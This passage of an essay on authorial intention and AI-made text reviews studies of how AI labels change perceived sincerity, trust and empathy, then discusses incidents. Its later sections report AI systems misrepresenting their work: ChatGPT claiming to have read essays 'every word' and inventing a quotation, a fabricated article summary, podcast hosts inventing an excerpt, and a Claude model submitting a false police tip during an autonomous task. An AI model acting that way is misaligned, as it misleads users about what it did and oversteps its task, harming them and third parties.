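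Labels also change how sincere a work seems. Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, showed 92 undergraduates 24 pictures of Bible stories made by OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Half of the students read that the pictures came from a college course called "Picturing the Bible", and half read, truthfully, that an AI had made them. Each student then rated the set as a whole. Those told that the pictures came from the course found them more likeable, more moving, more sincere and better at communicating ideas. The sincerity difference had a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap this large would rarely occur by chance if the label had no effect. However, it was one of eleven comparisons and would narrowly miss significance under a strict correction for that number.

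The paper prints an effect size of d = 0.22 for the overall rating, which would usually count as small. This doesn't match its other figures. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The averages were 5.12 and 4.47, the standard deviations were 0.80 and 0.97, and each group had 46 people:

d = (5.12 − 4.47) / √((0.80² + 0.97²) / 2) = 0.65 / 0.89 ≈ 0.73

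The printed test statistic, t = 3.52, also gives a d of about 0.73 (3.52 × √(2/46)). The printed 0.22 is close to the standard error of d for groups of this size, so it may have been printed in place of d by mistake. The effect of the label was therefore about three times as large as the printed value, between what researchers usually call medium and large.

Cunningham and colleagues also tracked the students' eyes during the ten seconds that each picture was on screen. The label made no reliable difference to how many places they looked at, how long they paused, how often they blinked or how wide their pupils were, although the two groups judged the pictures differently. An exploratory check suggested that viewers looked at faces for longer when they thought people had made the pictures. The human label also described the supposed makers as students who were studying how Christians had pictured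 their sacred stories, so viewers could imagine them caring about the subject. The pictures expressed nobody's faith, so they were not sincere in the sense that philosophers discuss, and viewers who found them sincere were giving credit to artists who did not exist.

In an experiment in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, participants attributed more sensitivity to the artist when they thought the artist was human (5.84 on average) than when they thought it was an AI (4.03; d = 0.68). They also reported feeling more emotion themselves, but this difference was about half as large (d = 0.35). Some of the work's effect on them evidently didn't depend on who they thought had made it. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) lists other studies in which people found works less emotional or moving when they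 were labeled as AI-made.

Labels seem to affect perceived meaning as well as feeling. Readers tend to rate comparisons as more meaningful, and to think of more interpretations for them, when they believe famous poets wrote them than when they believe a computer assembled them at random. This contrast is more extreme than the one between a poet and a current chatbot, whose words are not random.

Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, offers a theory of why this happens but no experiment. On this account, people value art by inferring the effort, insight and intention that a person put into it. Ordinary beliefs about creativity, which Dolese calls lay theories, shape what they expect that person's work to have been like. Viewers can't trace AI art to anyone's creative act, and Dolese expects them to feel anger and unease as a result. The theory predicts that people will accept AI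 art more readily when they see the AI as a tool in a person's hands than when it seems to work alone. It also predicts that perceived intention explains the lower ratings, but Wang and colleagues did not measure perceived intention. Their captions are hard for the theory to explain, because they closed most of the gap without supplying a human history. Dolese could answer that people may like a picture and still deny that it is authentic, and Wang and colleagues asked only about liking, pleasure and interest.

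### Whether ordinary people think art needs an intention

Elzė Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer asked ordinary people about a case much like Kraaijeveld's spilled paint. *The Folk Concept of Art* (Mikalonytė, 2025) describes their eight versions of a story about a painting. In some versions a person decides to paint, and in others she brushes against jars that spill onto a canvas. The result is either beautiful or dull, and critics either celebrate it or ignore it. Each participant read one version and rated how far they agreed that the object was art and that an artist had made it.

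People called the object art if it was beautiful, even when it was an accident that no critic had noticed. Intention alone was also enough, but recognition by critics alone was not. People were more willing to call the maker an artist if she had meant to paint, but beauty did not affect that judgement. A second study, about music, had broadly similar results, though its "unintentional" composer writes random notes while trying out a program, so she at least intends to write notes.

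People make the same separation for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) describes another experiment by Mikalonytė and Kneer, in which participants called AI-generated paintings art about as readily as human ones but were much less willing to call the AI an artist. They also attributed few intentions or other mental states to it. Most people in these experiments could therefore accept art without an artist, an idea that Vlaad defends for texts and Kraaijeveld rejects.

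Other experiments suggest that intention counts for more. Jucker, Barrett and Wlodarski (2014), in *I Just Don't Get It*, found that what people think an artist intended affects how they evaluate the work, and according to the encyclopedia it also guides which objects they classify as art. Kamber and Enoch gave participants, mostly art professionals or art lovers, 14 reasons for calling something art, and they chose those involving intention most often. These findings can be reconciled if people treat an artist's intention as a strong reason to call something art, but not the only one.

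All these experiments test whether people consider something art or how good they think it is, not what they think it means. A participant could call the beautiful spill art and still deny that it is about anything. To test whether ordinary readers think meaning depends on the author's intention, researchers would have to set that intention against a reading that the text supports. They could show people the imagined diary in which Golding gives the conch in *Lord of the Flies* no deeper purpose, and ask whether a reader who takes it to stand for civilisation has made a mistake. They could then tell a second group that a program generated the novel, leaving no author to consult, and ask the same question.

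### Readers' habits and theories of meaning

The experiments give good evidence that readers use a maker's intention as a clue to quality, since ratings change when researchers change only what people believe about a work's origin. The evidence that readers also use quality as a clue to intention is weaker, because none of the blind studies randomly assigned some people to enjoy a work more. Most of these studies also asked whether a human made something, which is only a rough substitute for asking whether anyone meant something by it. Someone may have a definite idea in mind when prompting a generator, and a person can also make marks by accident, such as by knocking over a jar of paint.

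Each of the main theories of meaning can explain these habits. Actual intentionalists can say that readers look for a maker because the maker's intention fixes the meaning. Conventionalists can say that readers care about intention for a practical reason, since a work that somebody planned is more likely to be worth interpreting. Those who tie meaning to a postulated author can point to the 68 percent of AI-made favourites that viewers credited to a human. Those viewers imagined a maker who suited the picture, and apparently enjoyed it no less for being wrong about who made it. An actual intentionalist can reply that they were also wrong about its meaning, without knowing it.

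Popular opinion alone wouldn't settle the matter, because the theories concern which interpretations are correct, and most readers could be mistaken about that. But popular opinion may have some bearing on what counts as art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think a definition of art should fit how ordinary people think about art. Others, such as Annelies Monseré, use people's intuitions only to show how the concept works in practice, not to prove a definition.

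Readers' habits matter most to conventionalism, since conventions are a kind of shared habit. If nearly everyone read poems as the work of someone who meant something by them, a conventionalist might have to count that habit among the conventions that give poems their meaning. The machine-written "What He Never Told Me" would then be about a silence between father and daughter partly because people read it as if a poet had written it, and could lose some of that meaning if people stopped reading such poems that way.

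## Experiments on how an AI label changes trust in a message and its sender

An AI label on a picture or a poem mostly lowers how much people like it. A label on a message can do more, because people also act on messages. The woman who reads the condolence note might doubt that her father was proud of her, lose trust in the friend who sent it, or stop feeling comforted. Psychologists have studied these reactions in separate experiments, with differing results.

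The differences might be explained by the hypothesis that an AI label reduces trust most when a message is meant to express the sender's own thoughts or feelings, and least when readers can check the content. For example, a passenger can check a train time against the timetable, but someone reading a condolence note has no similar way to confirm that the sender is sorry.

### Belief in the content

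Lawmakers have proposed AI labels partly so that people will read machine-written text more critically. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels make political messages less convincing. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone then read a persuasive message that a language model had written and the researchers had checked for errors. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about its source.

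The messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

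A small effect is still possible. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data, runs from 2.89 points less persuasion under the AI label than under the human one to 0.80 points more. A loss of 2.89 points would be about 30 percent of the average effect. Older participants reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also chose policies on which few people hold firm views. They called the model an "expert", so a plainer label might reduce persuasion more. But readers can weigh an argument for paying athletes without trusting whoever made it, as the hypothesis would predict.

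Summaries of research are a harder case because few readers compare them with the original paper. In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) showed 366 people in 11 countries, most with at least a master's degree, a blog post about research on food systems. Researchers had written some of the posts, and ChatGPT had generated others from a paper. Whichever kind they read, half the readers were told that a team had used AI to generate the post and half that a team had written it, so some were told something false. The AI statement had no significant effect on how readers rated the post's quality or on whether they planned to share it or look up the research.

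Posts that ChatGPT wrote but the researchers presented as human work got the lowest ratings. Disclosing that they came from ChatGPT raised their ratings, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). Keenan and colleagues think disclosure helped by removing ambiguity about the author. But readers in the undisclosed condition had been told that people wrote the posts, so this explanation works only if something in the prose made them doubt it. The AI statement also said that the authors had reviewed the content and took "full responsibility" for it, which the human statement didn't. That promise may have cancelled out a penalty that an AI label alone would have caused.

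In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 people with expertise in machine learning read research abstracts. Some were written by people, some were written by people and edited by a language model, and some were written entirely by the model. Half the readers had to guess which was which, and they did no better than chance. The other half were told. On a scale from −2 to 2, the readers who were told gave more trust to human-written abstracts (0.78 against 0.38) and to edited ones (0.83 against 0.28), but trust in fully generated abstracts was almost the same in both groups (0.54 against 0.51). The paper counts this last result as a gain from disclosure too, because only the 0.54 differs reliably from zero, but a difference of 0.03 is hardly a gain. Disclosure seems to have helped where it confirmed that a person had written the abstract.

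A label can change how people see content without changing whether they rely on it. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed 617 people a five-minute AI-generated video about the Pomodoro method, a way of dividing work into timed sessions that viewers could judge by trying it. A label in the corner of the screen made the video seem less authentic, but it had no direct effect on trust, perceived risk, or willingness to use or share the advice.

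Researchers have studied news in more detail than any of these. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, reviewed 47 studies and separated credibility (whether people find information believable) from trust (their willingness to rely on a source when they can't be sure of it). Of the 28 usable results on the credibility of news that people thought an AI had written, nine were mixed or depended on circumstances, eight showed no effect, six showed higher credibility and five showed lower credibility. The 15 usable results on trust were less favourable. Six showed no effect, five were mixed, four showed lower trust, and none showed higher trust.

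These counts give small and large studies equal weight and don't account for the size of each effect. Only ten of the studies concerned explicit disclosure of AI use, and only three of those gave a usable result on trust. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that readers can accept an AI-written story as accurate and still object to giving a machine responsibility for journalism. If so, a label mainly reduces trust in the sender.

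### Trust in the sender

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that admitting to using AI at work lowered trust every time, according to the university's news release *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20 percent less.

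Softer disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it, did not eliminate the loss of trust. Participants who often used AI themselves also lost trust. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use, so workers have a reason to disclose it if they expect to be found out, and a reason to keep quiet if they don't.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann try to explain why people who disclose AI use are trusted less. They argue that admitting AI use makes a person's conduct look less legitimate, meaning less proper for the setting. On their account, observers first sense that using AI is not the normal way to do the job. That prompts slower doubts about whether the person is committed to the work and whether the result is authentic, in the sense that it reflects the person's own judgement. These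 doubts then lower trust.

To see whether people think in these terms, the researchers asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had begun using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who found this inappropriate explained why. Some wrote that it wasn't common practice or that the acquaintance was "taking the easy route". But the question about morality had defined moral conduct as right and sincere, so it invited answers about authenticity. ChatGPT also scored the answers, though the researchers checked its work. In a second study, disclosing AI use lowered ratings of all three qualities, and the lower ratings statistically accounted for the loss of trust. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the lower ratings caused the distrust, since the experiment varied only the disclosure.

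If much of the loss of trust comes from AI use being unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Doubts about effort and sincerity could persist even in an office where everybody uses a chatbot. Schilke and Reimann's University of Arizona article, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, leaves open whether the penalty will fade.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the condolence note because it compares kinds of writing. The researchers showed 261 people in Japan six kinds of text, including descriptions such as an encyclopedia entry, reflections such as a diary entry, and letters. Readers rated the supposed author, were told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. A language model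 had written all the texts, so the researchers could vary the percentage they disclosed.

Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability all fell, and they fell further as the stated percentage rose. The researchers measured each quality by adding up six or seven ratings, each from −3 to 3. Authors of personal letters lost 2.0 more points for trustworthiness than authors of descriptions, 3.1 more for care and 3.8 more for likability, but 1.9 fewer for competence. The smaller drop in competence suggests that readers didn't take AI use in a letter as a sign that its writer couldn't write. One reader of a letter to a friend in hospital wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice" instead of a long letter written with AI.

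The design may exaggerate the losses. Readers formed an impression of a human author before they learned about the AI, so this resembled the exposure that reduced trust most in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Asking the same questions again immediately afterwards also suggests to readers that their answers should change.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of AI disclosures in news articles. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from the 34 who had noticed the disclosures. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. Some then read articles with a one-line disclosure, and others read articles with a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

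The one-line notice barely changed trust. The paragraph-long notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but not in political ones. Readers chose to subscribe to the invented news outlet in 50 percent of sessions without a disclosure, 44 percent with one line and 28 percent with a paragraph. Yet 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the paragraph. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so boredom or practice could explain part of the change. Still, the study suggests that assurances of human review don't reliably prevent a loss of trust, as Schilke and Reimann also found.

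### Feeling understood

Readers tend to rate language models' sympathetic messages highly when researchers don't reveal the source. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people with a psychology background and three language models replied to 101 posts by Reddit users seeking support. Other people rated the models' replies as more empathic, averaging 4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for the human replies. The paper also cites an analysis of 19 earlier results that found an average advantage for AI of about half a standard deviation.

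An AI label reduces that advantage. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies. AI generated the replies, but the researchers credited some to a human. People found those replies more empathic and supportive than the ones credited to AI, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The gap came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

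Some participants suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a reply labeled as human, and they found that reply less empathic and supportive. Even a truthful human label may therefore not fully protect the writer of a sympathetic message from this suspicion. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns more broadly in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". The experiments don't test that prediction, which concerns a world where people suspect every message.

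An AI label can cancel out the benefit of a well-worded message. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which AI replies generally made people feel better supported than human replies did, but this advantage disappeared when people believed an AI had replied. When the researchers labelled all the replies accurately, people felt equally heard by both, apparently because the AI's better wording made up for the label. The same paper describes a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI.

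People may still prefer a human when they can choose, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies also chose human contact when they wanted emotional engagement.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, expected an AI label to lower people's ratings of a text, but mostly found that it didn't. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending. GPT-4 had written half of the texts and people the other half. The researchers labelled the texts as written by a human, written by an AI, or gave no author, regardless of who had written them. Participants rated the quality of GPT-4's advice higher, at 4.02 out of 5 against 3.58 for the human advice. The AI label lowered quality ratings by 0.22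 points for GPT-4's texts and 0.12 for human ones, but these effects did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set. The label had no reliable effect on how far the author seemed to recognise, share or care about the friend's feelings. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion in a second experiment with 500 people.

There is little controlled evidence on apologies, although some philosophers think that an apology needs a speaker. Nakano and colleagues included one apology letter, but they grouped it with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article and gave no separate figure for it. Writers of the texts in that group lost about as much trust as writers of encyclopedia entries and other descriptions. One reader who learned that AI had contributed 10 percent of the apology doubted that it was sincere.

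The table shows the main results. The effects are on different scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| What people judged | Study | People | What happened when they learned or believed that AI was involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content: policy messages | Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | 1.0 point less persuasion than with a human label, on a 100-point scale; not significant |
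| Content: research blogs | Keenan and colleagues | 366 | No significant effect on perceived quality |
| Content: research abstracts | Akpinar and colleagues | 69 | Almost no change for AI-generated abstracts; higher trust in edited and human ones when readers knew the source |
| Content: instructional video | Fu and colleagues | 617 | Seemed less authentic; no direct effect on trust |
| Content and sender: news | Licenji and Hoxha | 47 studies | Credibility lower in 5 of 28 results; trust lower in 4 of 15 |
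| Sender: people and firms at work | Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, reported by Ober | Over 5,000 | Trust 16 to 20 percent lower in three examples |
| Sender: authors of six kinds of text | Nakano and colleagues | 261 | Trust lower for all kinds, most for personal letters |
| Sender: news outlet | Prajod and colleagues | 34 | Subscriptions in 44 percent of sessions with one line and 28 percent with a paragraph, against 50 percent with no notice |
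| Feeling: replies to one's own troubles | Rubin and colleagues | 6,282 | Less empathic and supportive than with a human label |
| Feeling: advice for a friend | Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | Quality 0.1 to 0.2 points lower out of 5 than with a human label; not significant |

### Whether labels cost most where the sender's mind matters

The results fit the hypothesis, since the label mostly had little effect on how people judged content, and the clearest losses concerned senders and sympathy. But the studies differ in country, year, wording and method, so comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence. Nakano and colleagues used one procedure throughout and found larger losses for letters than for descriptions. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that offered shared feeling and care.

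The diary entry doesn't fit the idea that an AI label reduces trust most when the author's mind is the point of the writing. Nakano and colleagues included it alongside reflections on a career and on growing up, and people who wrote these reflections lost no more trust than people who wrote descriptions, within the study's margin of error. This suggests a narrower hypothesis, that a label reduces trust most when a message is supposed to show that its sender paid attention to a particular person, as a letter to a friend in hospital is and a diary entry isn't.

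The narrower version also helps explain Festor and colleagues' result. Their participants judged advice about somebody else's breakup, so nobody was supposed to be thinking of the participants themselves. Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own troubles and were waiting for someone to respond. The two studies also used different texts and questions, so a proper test would give the same replies to people who had asked for help and to onlookers.

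Schilke and Reimann's results are harder to explain with the hypothesis. A professor's grades don't express tenderness toward a student, and a client can look at a designer's work. People may trust professionals partly for their effort and judgement, which are also part of the sender's mind in a broad sense. But if the hypothesis counts them, almost every message from a person depends on its sender's mind, and the hypothesis predicts much less.

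AI labels also reduce trust in some factual claims. Prajod and colleagues describe a study in which people judged headlines less accurate if they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they thought an AI had contributed to it. Somebody could check such claims, but a person scrolling past a headline rarely does, and most patients can't. The effect of a label probably depends on whether readers can check the claim themselves at the time, as viewers of the Pomodoro video could.

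### Telling warranted distrust from prejudice

Most of these experiments changed the label and kept the text the same. A loss of trust in them isn't necessarily prejudice, because a label can be evidence about things outside the text, such as whether anyone checked it. Keenan and colleagues set out a model in which readers treat a researcher's effort to write clearly as a sign that the research is worth reading, since weak research wouldn't justify the effort. A chatbot makes clear writing easy, so clarity becomes a weaker sign, and readers aren't prejudiced if they rely on it less.

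A loss of trust is warranted, then, to the extent that it matches a real difference in what the reader relies on:

unwarranted loss = (trust without label − trust with label) − (reliability without label − reliability with label)

As an invented example, suppose that 90 percent of friends who write their own condolences feel what they express, and that 75 percent of those who admit to using a chatbot do. If a recipient knows these rates and a friend admits to using a chatbot, her confidence that he feels what he wrote should fall from 90 to 75 percent. If it falls to 50 percent, the last 25 points of the drop are unwarranted.

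If a chatbot feels nothing, its "I am so sorry" is worthless as a report of feeling, and a reader who is no longer comforted by the idea that someone is sorry has made no mistake. But the reply may still describe her situation accurately, and she can see that for herself. She would be prejudiced if the label also made her think the reply had misunderstood her. Festor and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind, and they report that the loss in Rubin and colleagues' work seemed to come from a perceived lack of shared feeling and motivation to help. In that respect, participants seem to have discounted roughly the right things.

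In the headline study, by contrast, the researchers thought people took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. If an editor had approved the headline, the distrust would be based on a misunderstanding. A clearer label might correct that misunderstanding, but it would not remove a dislike of AI.

The drop in trust that Schilke and Reimann found with gentler wording looks more like prejudice, since it occurred even when people read that AI had only proofread the text. But readers may have doubted the claim, knowing that someone who had pasted in a whole AI draft might say the same. An experimenter could remove that doubt by showing them a recording of the edits. A smaller drop would then mean that they had been suspicious of the writer, while an unchanged drop would mean that they objected to AI itself.

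Some experiments vary a message's real source and its stated source independently, which separates the effect of the words from the effect of the label. Keenan and colleagues did this, and Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) did it with answers from doctors and a chatbot in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*. To learn how much distrust the label deserves, researchers also need to measure whether the sender or the content was reliable. With factual claims, they could compare the drop in readers' belief with the real difference in error rates.

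For personal messages, researchers would have to observe what the senders did next. In one possible experiment, a participant costs another money by neglecting a task, privately rates how sorry they are, and writes an apology. Writers choose whether to use a chatbot, because in ordinary life the label describes people who made that choice. Each writer later gets an unannounced chance to repay the money. Recipients see the apology with or without a truthful label and bet on whether the writer will repay. If chatbot users repay less often, some distrust is warranted, and comparing the bets with the repayment rates shows whether recipients distrust them too much. The researchers could then tell a second group of recipients how often each kind of writer repaid. If the two rates were equal and these recipients still bet less on the chatbot users, they would be acting on prejudice.

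## Reviews, incidents and surveys from everyday use

In everyday use, people form their own opinions about what produced a text, instead of being given a label at random. Some state these opinions publicly, including in buyers' reviews. A few well-documented incidents show in more detail what someone took a machine's words to mean, though one incident can't show how common that interpretation is. Surveys reach more people, but they record only what people say when asked.

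### Accusations in book reviews

In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 1,577 Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books early in 2026. The books came from eight categories, including generative AI, computer security, American history and gardening. The language model GPT-5.2 rated how prominent suspicion of AI authorship was, from 1 to 10, in each of the 863 reviews that gave three stars or fewer. Dibia told it not to give a high score just because the book was about AI, and counted a score of 5 or more as an accusation. Dibia also checked 50 reviews by hand without seeing its scores, and disagreed with the model about one.

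Only 38 of the 863 reviews, or 4.4 percent, counted as accusations. Thirteen of these were among the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, and all concerned the same three titles. Every other category had at least one accusation, but at a rate below 6 percent. Dibia deliberately collected the harshest and most visible reviews, so these figures describe prominent criticism, not the opinions of typical readers.

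Two of the 38 reviews were not accusations of AI authorship. One, from 2018, seems to have suspected a human ghostwriter. Among the other 36, eight reviewers pointed to the prose style, such as its em dashes, seven to shallow content, four to poor writing, two to factual errors and one to a departure from the author's usual manner. Seven gave no evidence. The remaining seven gave more concrete reasons. Four had noticed apparent AI output in the book, such as a colouring-book figure with leaves growing out of its head, and three doubted that the author existed.

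Dibia doesn't know which of the books AI wrote, but at least two of the accusations were wrong, because reviewers in 2024 and 2025 accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing. Reviewers also cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas frequent users of language models in an earlier study cited flawless grammar. Some of the books may have come from older, clumsier models, so both groups could be right about what they read.

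Readers explained a book's faults differently depending on its subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13 percent of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 7 percent for technical books on other subjects and 4 percent for non-technical books. Reading about chatbots may bring them to mind as an explanation, but books about AI may also contain more AI-generated text. Self-published books drew more suspicion than books from established publishers, which fits the second explanation, but Dibia could not separate the two.

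In the experiments on pictures and poems, people tended to attribute work they liked to a human. The reviews show reviewers attributing work that disappointed them to a machine, without being asked to guess. The reviews don't show whether the disappointment or the suspicion usually came first.

The reviewers also had different kinds of complaint. One complained that a herbal guide showed photographs of the wrong plants, which would be a reason to stop relying on it whoever wrote it. The same reviewer said that the author didn't exist. If so, nobody had put their reputation behind the book's claims, and readers who believed those claims because they thought an expert had made them were mistaken.

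These complaints hardly show in the figures that shoppers see first. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars from more than 4,600 reviews, although nine of its 18 most prominent critical reviews blamed AI. Accused books also ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than other books. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so the sample would miss any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

Dibia discloses in the paper that Claude drafted some sections, which Dibia then revised, and takes responsibility for all the content. If asserting something means being answerable for it, the claims in those sections are Dibia's, even where Claude wrote the words.

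### A podcast about a blank page

Google's research tool NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast in which two synthetic voices discuss them. For *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2026) uploaded a file containing one blank page and generated 20 podcasts from it. Most sounded convincing. In one, a host announced the subject as "topic redacted, awaiting remaining source material", so the system seems to have read its own template aloud. The other host sounded impressed by what was evidently an instruction to include a memorable quotation.

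In another episode the system followed that instruction. A host read a supposed excerpt, "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance", and added "Chills, right?" Rettberg searched the web and a large archive of books and found no source for it. In a third episode the memorable detail was "xx", which the hosts discussed as a recurring motif.

Rettberg interprets the conduit in the sentence as the language model, through which language flows. On this reading, the conduit must stay hidden because listeners who learned that even a podcast can be artificial would lose their sense of what is human. Rettberg then wonders whether this reading goes too far, and recalls Knapp and Michaels's claim that marks made by chance only resemble words. Rettberg answers that with AI texts "authorial intention may be gone, but everything else remains", including the context,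 the text and its reception.

Somebody at Google apparently intended each episode to contain a striking quotation, but nobody chose this one. A reader could imagine an author who is slyly confessing to being a machine, or equally well one who is writing a fantasy novel about a hidden portal. Rettberg notes that video games often use "conduit" for something like a portal. If a person had written the sentence, the rest of the book would probably show which author fits, but the rest of the book doesn't exist. Most of the support for Rettberg's interpretation comes from the sentence's place in an article about AI podcasts. By quoting it there, Rettberg does for the sentence roughly what Vlaad's photographer does for the rocks.

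In another test, Rettberg uploaded a Norwegian joke that turns on the word *mus*, which means "mouse" and is also slang for the vagina. A man who has saved a fairy wishes for an insatiable one and gets a mouse that eats 34 meatballs. The hosts, speaking English, missed the pun and explained the joke as a tale about being careful what you wish for. People who tell this joke intend the pun, and anyone who knows Norwegian can find it in the words, so intentionalists and conventionalists would both call the explanation a failure. Neither group has a comparable way to show that Rettberg is wrong about the conduit.

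The host's claim to be quoting an excerpt was clearly false, because the document had no words in it. A listener who had uploaded forty pages might not have noticed a false quotation.

### The essays that ChatGPT had not opened

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg posted screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it replied that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent links, and it praised each essay warmly. She grew suspicious and asked whether it was really reading them. It answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić discuss the conversation at length.

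When she pointed this out, the chatbot apologised and said that one website had blocked it but that it could usually read articles on another. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the articles on the other site either, so its seemingly candid apology contained a new falsehood.

Willison describes a similar, earlier case from 2024 in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*. Patel, an editor at the news site The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to one of his articles. The Verge had blocked ChatGPT from opening its pages, and ChatGPT invented a summary. Patel and Guinzburg could both catch the invention because they had written the originals. Someone who wanted a summary of a stranger's article would have had to read the article to check, which is the work they were trying to avoid. Incidents like these therefore come to light mostly when the user already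 knows the answer, so they can't show how many others go unnoticed.

In *LLMs*, a post from the same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that "lie after lie" came out of the machine, but added an asterisk to say that language models don't really lie, because they don't really have intentions. He also rejected the chatbot's admission that it had been "careless and dishonest", since he thought it was only putting words together in context. Still, he found no better word than "lie" to describe what Guinzburg had been through.

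His asterisk follows from the usual definition of lying, but it assumes an answer to a question researchers could investigate. The relevant belief is unusually easy to define, because the system had received either the text of an essay or only a link. Researchers could test whether a network represents that difference while it produces "I am actually reading them". If it did, the reply would be closer to a lie than an ordinary invention is. If it didn't, the network would have been continuing the conversation with what an editor's assistant would typically say.

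Defining deception by its effects gives a quicker answer, because the replies led Guinzburg to believe something false. Training may also explain why they did so. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots give more positive feedback on work a user is invested in, and they think this is a natural result of training on what raters prefer. If raters liked hearing that the assistant had read their work with care, their mistaken belief that it had done so helped to produce the behaviour, as with the hoverfly.

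Stone and Stojnić imagine the same dialogue coming from a bot secretly run by a crowd of quick human workers, or from one that mindlessly stitches together passages from existing texts. The user would have the same experience as with the real chatbot, and on their account the sentences would mean the same. They conclude that developers should judge all three by the same standards when deciding what to fix.

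That seems right for accuracy, since "every word" is equally false in each case, but it leaves out part of what a user could reasonably feel. If a hidden worker had typed that sentence, Guinzburg could blame that person for lying to her about her writing. Since a chatbot produced it, she can blame the company for releasing a system that made such claims, but nobody there knew what the chatbot was writing to her.

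Leading chatbots can now open links, and Marcus expected even the stronger models of 2025 to do better at this task. But a user still can't tell from a warm, plausible answer whether the system opened the page.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the submission indicated that the sender might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached detectives.

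The police and the press described the event in terms that imply different things about the model. The police called the tip false information, which was accurate because the model had no information about the murder. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) described the model in its headline as "posing as a person" who might know something. Posing normally involves wanting to be taken for something one is not. The published facts don't show that the model wanted this, and its instructions explain the submission without it, because a system that has to invent a suitable task for a page that collects tips will probably submit one.

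A person who did the same thing would know that detectives read such forms, which is why the word "posing" comes so easily to mind. It is unclear whether the model represented anyone as reading the form, though any reasoning it generated at the time might help to answer that. Even a clear plan to complete the form wouldn't amount to an intention to communicate with the police.

The police didn't need an answer to treat the submission as a tip, because they had set up the form so that anything sent through it counts as one. Nobody at Anthropic had intended to tell the police anything. Its staff had asked for tasks in general and left the choice to the model, whereas the funeral home's condolences were dictated.

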